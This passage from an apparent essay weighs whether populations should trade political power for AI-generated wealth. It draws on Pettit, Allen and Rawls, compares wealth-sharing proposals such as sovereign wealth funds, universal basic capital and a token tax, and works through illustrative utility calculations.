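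Taylor's random electorate is a good argument against treating each person's vote as sacred. But it gives little support to the offer, because with a random electorate ordinary people could still remove a bad government, whereas under the offer nobody could.

### Living at the payer's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to dependence itself, which would make the offer troubling even if money never lost its value and the payer never missed a payment. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, he argues that people are unfree when somebody else can interfere in their choices at will, whether or not that person ever does, and he calls this domination. The slave of a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Pettit later used the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose doting husband lets her do almost anything she wants but could legally forbid it.

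A household on $4 million a year would be in a similar position if the payer could stop the money whenever it chose. Raising the payment to $40 million would not help, since the payer could stop that too. Even if the payer had an excellent character, the household would still depend on its goodwill. A way for the recipients to enforce the payments and challenge the payer's decisions would help.

This makes power more than a kind of insurance, but some price for it could still be worth accepting. Pettit treats freedom from domination as a goal for governments to promote, so losing some freedom in one relationship can be worthwhile if people gain more in others. A secure income lets a worker leave a bullying employer or a wife leave a controlling husband, which is partly why Pettit has defended a basic income. The offer would free many people from employers and husbands like these, but it would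 put them all under one much more powerful master. If that master also controlled the police and the courts, the trade would probably be a bad one.

One difficulty is that people are always partly at one another's mercy. In a democracy, a large enough majority could take away a minority's income, and constitutional checks make this harder but not impossible. Living under the payer therefore differs only in degree from living among fellow citizens, though the difference is large. A hostile majority would have to organise, win votes and get past the courts, whereas the payer would only have to give an order.

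### A share in making the rules

The political theorist Danielle Allen reaches a stricter conclusion in *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023). She argues that people need both to direct their own lives and to help shape their society's decisions. She therefore considers political liberties part of a good life as well as a way to protect it, and holds that a society may not sacrifice them for material gain. In his Tanner lecture, Rawls had left open the possibility that political liberties are mainly a means of preserving other liberties, whereas Allen also values them for their own sake.

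Allen's objection differs from Pettit's. Suppose the payments came from an automated system that nobody could alter or switch off. The recipients would have no master whose moods they had to fear, so Pettit's objection would lose much of its force, at least if the system itself did not rule them. Allen's objection would remain, because people would live under arrangements they had no part in making and could not change. L Rudolf L's rich and static version of Norway is troubling for much the same reason.

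Hart's doubt about the active citizen also applies here, since many people avoid politics and seem to live well. Allen's defenders can reply that what matters is the opportunity to take part, because someone who never attends a meeting can start if the council plans a motorway through their garden.

Taylor's point about inference is a more serious problem for Allen's conclusion. Even if helping to govern is essential to a good life, so are health and time with family, and people routinely accept a little less of one for much more of another. Allen's argument gives a strong reason to refuse the offer, which requires selling nearly all political power, but a less convincing reason to reject every smaller trade.

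### The welfarist answer

Welfarists hold that only wellbeing matters in itself, so power matters only for what it secures. They can explain Pettit's example of the kind master without a separate wrong of domination. Real masters were rarely kind for long, and slaves lived in fear that a kind master would change. If a master were certain never to interfere, and the slave knew it, it would be hard to name anything in the slave's life that was worse than in a free person's. On this view, the example troubles people because they cannot put aside their sense of risk, even when told to assume that the master will never interfere.

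Welfarists can also count the harm that dependence does while the payments continue. Recipients might flatter the payer, watch what they say or feel humiliated, all of which would lower the utility of accepting. At γ = 2, if living at the payer's mercy lowered utility by 0.5, a hundredfold rise in consumption would still leave the household better off. If it lowered utility by 1, a sixth of what a year of life is worth today, no transfer could make up for it. A welfarist who thinks the harm is that large can therefore reject the offer at any price without believing that power is sacred.

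The welfarist's best argument is that an absolute rule protects even a small liberty when doing so causes enormous harm. Rawls allows governments to regulate liberties, for example by deciding who speaks when in a debate, but not to restrict them for the public good. Suppose that banning one tiny political party would somehow lead to a cure for cancer. Lexical order forbids the ban even if the party's own members want it. Few people would let millions die to avoid so small a loss of liberty.

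Welfarism has its own difficulty, because people get used to subordination. Rawls considers a caste society whose members believe that nature or God fixed their ranks, so even the lowest do not feel humiliated. He answers that a just society cannot depend on false beliefs, and that people who understand their society know institutions can change. A regime with permanent control of advanced AI would weaken this answer, because its subjects might correctly believe they could never change it. If they were also content, a welfarist who measured only contentment would have no objection to the regime.

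Many welfarists would say that such people lack something valuable, because wellbeing includes directing one's own life. These welfarists would agree with Allen that a share of power is part of a good life, and would disagree only about whether enough of anything else can outweigh it.

### People in severe poverty

An absolute rule against selling power is hardest to defend to people like the parent of a sick child in a family that lives on $800 a year. The money could buy food and medicine, which the parent's vote may never have brought. A welfarist would advise the parent to accept if the payments are reasonably secure and there is no better way to get help.

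Rawls allows for such cases. In 1971 he wrote that until people can meet their basic wants, the urgency of their interest in liberty can't be settled in advance. In the revised edition, he allows a society to deny equal liberties only when this is necessary to reach conditions in which everyone can enjoy them. That could justify giving up liberties temporarily, but not selling them permanently.

Taylor asks how rich a society must be before the priority of liberty applies. It must be able to pay for courts and police, and its people also need schooling, access to the media and enough leisure to think about how they want to live. They do not need enough money to carry out every plan, such as starting a business. By this standard, the exception for poverty would end far below $4 million a year, and probably well below the average American income. A payer could not use the exception to justify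 buying power from people who already live comfortably.

The exception also does not excuse a payer who could easily help the poor without taking their power. If AI has made the payer enormously rich, the payer could simply send the money, so the sacrifice of liberty is not necessary in Rawls's sense. The parent may still be right to accept, just as a drowning man may be right to sign away his house to the only person with a boat, but the payer acts wrongly by demanding power in return for the money.

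Political power can also help poor people get what they need. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because governments that face elections and critical newspapers have strong reasons to prevent one. He also noted that democratic India had failed to end everyday malnutrition, so having a vote does not guarantee having enough to eat. But a poor population that sold its political power for food would be without one of its main protections if the food stopped coming. If it had to make some concession, it would do better to agree to one with a fixed end date and keep its elections and free press in the meantime.

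## Comparing proposals by the wealth they give and the control they leave

People can often have both wealth and power, although the offer of great wealth in return for power assumes that they must give up one to get the other. Someone who owns shares in a company receives dividends and can usually vote on who runs it. In the industrial countries, most people gained the vote over roughly the same period that they became much richer. A government that wanted to share the wealth from AI could hand out either the income the machines produce or ownership of the machines, which would bring the income with it.

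Control does sometimes cost money. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) models a government that pays everyone an income out of AI profits. The government can afford this sooner if a few companies dominate the market, because weak competition keeps their profits high, but those companies would also hold much of the power. Shareholders who vote to delay a dangerous product also give up some profit. In such cases, control costs the difference between what people would receive with it and without it, which may be much less than the whole fortune on offer.

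### From charity to a switch on the machine

In June 2026 Trammell and Ho ordered the main proposals by how much control recipients would get over capital, meaning the companies, buildings and machines that produce income. The order does not depend on how much each proposal would pay. The table follows it, from least control to most, and adds what recipients could do if the payments stopped.

| Form of sharing | Who controls the capital | What recipients could do if payments stopped |
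|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Appeal to other donors |
| Universal basic income | Private owners, whom the state taxes and regulates | Elect a different government |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | Elect a different government, which would already own the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen, as a shareholder | Vote at company meetings, sue, or sell the shares |
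| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen, with a device that directs or stops particular machines | Switch the machines off |

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of assets whose returns go to citizens or public services. It collects dividends even if a company moves abroad, whereas a basic income depends on taxing companies that do business in the country. Universal basic capital gives everyone income-producing assets of their own, so the dividends reach people without passing through the government.

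With kill switches, people could stop production much as striking workers do. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that, done badly, it would be immensely dangerous. They include it to show how far physical control could go.

They also caution that control has more than one dimension. Citizens might have more influence through a fund that held a third of a company and used its votes aggressively than if 300 million of them each held a few shares and never voted.

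The ordering also depends on who controls the state. A sovereign wealth fund gives citizens more control than a basic income only if they can replace the government that runs it. Under the offer, elections would no longer decide who held power, so with a state fund, whoever ruled would control both the companies and the police. Citizens might then be safer with many private owners who could check the ruler, even though private ownership formally leaves citizens with less control.

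### Cash or control

Even if control makes people more secure, the state does not have to provide it. Trammell and Ho compare the decision to the choice between giving poor people food stamps and giving them cash. People with a basic income could buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, depending on how much security they wanted. They could also spend everything and trust that the next payment would come.

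Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide control anyway. First, people may save too little, because they are used to earning a living and to a government that looks after them. Second, some investments are open only to large investors, so a public fund could be cheaper than millions of small accounts, and it could vote on behalf of owners who would struggle to organise themselves. Third, spreading ownership protects people besides the owner. They mention the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect gun owners' neighbours from an oppressive state.

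Protecting other people is the most important of these reasons for judging the exchange. One person's voting share almost never decides anything, so a sensible buyer would pay very little extra for it. If everyone reasons this way, most people will choose shares without votes and a few buyers will end up with control. Votes are cheap to buy because of this same gap between private and collective interest. Handing out cash does nothing to close the gap, and handing out shares closes it only if the law also limits how many people can sell.

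The food-stamp comparison also makes cash look safer than it is. Someone who received too little food can buy more the next week, but a population that has spent its basic income and later needs control of the machines might find nobody willing to sell it.

### Questions to ask about an offer

Because the same sum can come with very different amounts of control, anyone judging an offer should ask:

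1. **What power would people surrender?** A promise not to strike for five years leaves votes and courts in place. Command of an automated army may leave nothing.
2. **Who could stop the payments?** It matters whether one official could do it, or whether a parliament, a court and several companies would all have to agree.
3. **What could recipients do about it?** They need something that would still work after the surrender, such as a vote that can remove the payer or a machine they can switch off.
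4. **Could they regain the power?** A lease with an end date is safer than a sale, provided that somebody can enforce the end date.
5. **What would happen if they refused?**

The answer to the last question can show that a seemingly bad bargain is a good one. Suppose that a port will install robots within a year whatever its dockers do, and its owner offers each of them a pension for life if they give up the right to strike. Strikes will be worthless once the robots are installed, so the dockers would be giving up at most a year of bargaining power, and the pension is almost entirely a gain. If they judged the pension as payment for lasting power, they would turn it down and lose the power anyway.

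The same applies to a whole population. If AI will strip people of power whether or not they accept a transfer, and accepting makes nothing worse, they should accept the transfer even if the extra consumption is worth little to them.

It is hard to know whether the power is really doomed, and the buyer has every reason to say it is. One docker may be right that refusing alone would change nothing, but all the dockers in the country together could delay the robots for a decade or get the law changed. People therefore need to ask what would happen if everyone who could act together refused. They should also compare the payment with the best terms they could get while their power lasts, which might include shares in the port.

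### Public wealth funds

In 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to the plan as quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The quoted passage leaves open how to finance the fund and does not mention voting rights in the companies. OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), so the proposal is more an invitation to discuss the idea than a firm offer.

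Gardels adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, it would own half of each company after about 28 years. Workers could lose most of their leverage long before then.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would at once give a public fund half the equity of any company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. Each company would issue new shares to the fund. The fund would get half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. A seven-person commission would vote the shares and place directors on the companies' boards. Those directors could put public safety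 or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it.

Citizens would gain both power and wealth at the expense of existing shareholders, so this is not an exchange of one for the other. The initial payment would be modest. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5% of the fund would give each American a little over $1,000 a year. For a household of three that lives on $40,000 a year, that is a rise of about 8%. The fund would have to be about 1,300 times as large to raise the household's consumption a hundredfold.

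The payments are also less certain than the votes. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, but Congress would still have to approve the spending and could choose a smaller amount. The president would appoint all seven commissioners, subject to Senate approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. If one party held all three offices, it would control every list, and the main restraint would be a limit of four commissioners from the same party. Citizens would therefore control the companies only by electing the politicians who choose the commissioners.

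The strongest practical objection is that the tax could discourage investment. A government that has taken half of the shares once might do something similar again, and investors who feared this would build less or build abroad. The sponsor's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a rule covering companies that move offshore but keep their American managers or most of their shareholders, but such a rule cannot make people invest. The $7 trillion estimate uses share prices from before any such tax. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

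A smaller public stake has Republican support. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump favoured giving the public a stake in AI companies and preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, July 2026) covered a report that OpenAI had discussed handing over 5% of its shares. At the $850 billion valuation in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, and paying out 5% of it a year would give each American about $6. Even that payment is not guaranteed, because income from the government's existing shareholdings returns to the government with no use fixed in advance (Fortune, 2026).

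A stake of this size might even reduce the public's control. Five percent of the votes is too little to direct a company, but a government that owned the shares would lose money whenever it restricted the company. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation. This conflict of interest would exist whatever their motives, and citizens could end up with less protection in return for almost no money.

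### A token tax and a universal income

Taxes can raise money without changing who owns anything. AI language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and their providers often charge by the token. Under the scheme in *Position*, a 10% token tax would add 10 cents to each dollar charged. The cloud company whose computers run the model would check the token count from the outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from the inside.

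The government would collect the tax where people use the AI, so a country with no AI companies could still raise revenue. This would benefit most of the world, although countries that host the leading companies might block the tax. The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a business that bought a chatbot from another business would not pay it. If companies did most of their AI work internally, the tax might miss much of the wealth it was meant to share.

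Citizens would give up no power by adopting a token tax, but they would not gain much either. A later government could repeal the tax or keep the proceeds. The tax would also make the state depend on AI instead of people's wages for revenue, and *Position* expects this shift to make governments lose interest in their citizens. Spending the proceeds on shares for everyone would partly solve this problem. The tax could also start before anyone had agreed on how to divide the companies.

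A universal income goes further in the direction of money without control. The Sanders summary quotes Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, calling for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government". Nayebi calculates what a much smaller income would require. The government can afford it without new taxes or new jobs when

public share of AI profits × (1 − running costs) × AI profits as a share of GDP ≥ income as a share of GDP.

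Nayebi sets the income at 11% of GDP, or about $10,000 a person in the United States today. If the government collects 15% of AI profits, its current share in the model, those profits have to reach 73% of GDP to fund this income, ignoring running costs. If it collects a third, they have to reach only a third of GDP. This requires AI to become 5 to 6 times as productive as earlier automation in the first case and about 3 times as productive in the second.

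An income of that size would lift the household of three from $40,000 to $70,000 if its members kept their jobs. If they lost their jobs, the household would have $30,000, unless the economy had grown. The recipients would own nothing, and one budget vote could end the payments. A government that relied on large AI profits would also have a reason to protect the dominant companies from competitors. Nayebi's result shows that the money could exist, but Nayebi treats market concentration as an advantage even though it would make the money least secure.

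### Guaranteed access to AI

Another proposal is to give people access to AI itself. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki set out a goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" and argue that a future with widely shared power is safer. A capable assistant could help someone challenge a landlord, start a business or organise a campaign, whereas cash can buy that help only if somebody is willing to sell it.

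The proposed guarantee is weaker than the goal. Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right* presents OpenAI's case for a "Right to AI" comparable to clean water or electricity, but the proposed right excludes direct access to the most advanced systems. There are good safety reasons for this, since some of those systems could help people build weapons. But relative power depends on the gap between what ordinary people can use and what the largest organisations can use. If everyone's assistant became ten times as capable while the best private systems became a thousand times as capable, people would be able to do more but would have less relative power. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* raises a similar concern, warning that established companies could extend their advantages if only the largest institutions had the most capable agents.

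Access also leaves the provider in charge, because it can close an account, change the model or raise the price. Users have little recourse if their only means of organising a protest is the provider's own assistant. A guaranteed share of computing power, on machines owned by a city or cooperative, would be harder to cut off because people could choose which model to run on it. A large company could buy up these shares as cheaply as votes if people were free to sell them, but banning sales would require someone to monitor how people used their shares, which creates a different danger.

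Of these proposals, only the Sanders bill would transfer enough votes to change what AI companies do, and it is the least likely to pass soon. The others would mostly send money or services to people whose security would still depend on elections, so those proposals would be enough only while elections work.

### A larger payment or a safer one

Suppose people must choose between two plans. Plan A pays for 100 times today's consumption but leaves recipients with little control and carries a 1% yearly risk of death. Plan B pays for only 3 times today's consumption, but it comes from assets that recipients can defend, and the yearly risk of death is 0.1%. These risks are invented, because nobody has measured them for any real proposal.

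As in the yearly break-even rule, a plan is worth u(c)/(ρ + h), where ρ is the discount rate and h the hazard. With ρ at 2%:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Value at γ = 2 | 6.99/0.03 = 233 | 6.67/0.021 = 317 |
| Value at γ = 1 | 10.61/0.03 = 354 | 7.10/0.021 = 338 |

Today's consumption with no hazard is worth 6/0.02 = 300. At γ = 2, plan A is worse than this baseline and plan B is better. Under log utility (γ = 1), both plans are better than the baseline, and plan A is better than plan B by about 5%.

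The next table changes one number at a time and gives the point at which the result would flip.

| What changes | At γ = 2, plan A would win if it | At γ = 1, plan B would win if it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A's hazard (1%) | fell below 0.20% | rose above 1.14% |
| Plan B's hazard (0.1%) | rose above 0.86% | fell below 0.008% |
| Plan A's consumption (100) | no amount is enough | fell below 63 |
| Plan B's consumption (3) | fell below 0.47 | rose above 4.2 |
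| Discount rate (2%) | rose above 18% | fell below 1.7% |

At γ = 2, plan B would still lead even if it halved people's present consumption. Plan A leads at γ = 1, but a slightly more patient population would choose plan B. The two plans tie when γ is about 1.05. At 1.26, the estimate from happiness surveys, plan B leads by 331 to 289. Someone who prefers plan A given these hazards has to believe that utility is almost exactly logarithmic, or that γ is even lower.

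The severity of the loss matters more than any of these factors. If people who lost their payments returned to today's consumption and stayed there safely, plan A would score higher even at γ = 2, though only by 333 to 332. If they fell to half of today's consumption, plan B would again score higher, by 329 to 316. Plan B's advantage therefore comes mostly from protecting people against falling below today's consumption.

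Refusing both plans may not be safe either. Suppose plan A is the only offer, and people who refuse it keep today's consumption but lose their power anyway, so they face the same 1% hazard. Refusal is then worth 6/0.03 = 200, so plan A, at 233, is better even at γ = 2. If they are unsure whether they would lose power, they can average the 200 with the 300 that refusal is worth if they keep their power and face no hazard, weighting each by its probability. Plan A is better when the chance of losing power anyway is above 67%. A population that puts that chance at 50% should refuse, while one that is nearly certain of losing power should accept, although it should first find out whether it could have plan B instead.

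### Mistakes in judging an offer

The value of a proposal depends on who sets later payments as well as on the size of the first. Alaska's sovereign wealth fund has paid residents a yearly dividend for decades. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but the legislature sets the dividend. Although Alaskans can vote out legislators who cut it, the dividend fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in the Sanders bill.

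Legal ownership also does not guarantee control. A share protects its owner only if courts will enforce it, and managers can weaken it without breaking the law, for example by issuing new shares to their friends or by selling the best technology cheaply to another company they own. The Sanders bill guards against the first of these by giving the fund a matching stake whenever a company issues more shares. But shareholders usually vote only a few times a year, and the people who operate an AI system could use it to seize power within hours. Owners who cannot see what the system is doing or stop it would then have only a claim to compensation from whoever took power.

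People who worry about both of these mistakes can make the opposite mistake of ignoring the risks of dispersed power. Suppose plan B gave 100 million people the means to cause a worldwide catastrophe, and each had only a 1 in 10 billion chance of doing so in any year. Together they would create a hazard of about 1% a year. Even without plan B's original hazard, that would cut its value at γ = 2 from 317 to 222, below plan A's. Rival groups with powerful AI might also race each other to build weapons, or fail to agree on a response to an emergency.

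The danger of dispersed power depends on what each person can do alone. If every citizen owned a switch that could turn off one small machine, a malicious owner could do little harm, while a tenth of the population acting together could stop a tenth of production. A switch that let any one owner shut down the electricity grid would be far more dangerous and would give the public no more leverage than a well-organised strike. In either case, a hacker who broke into the system could use all the switches at once.
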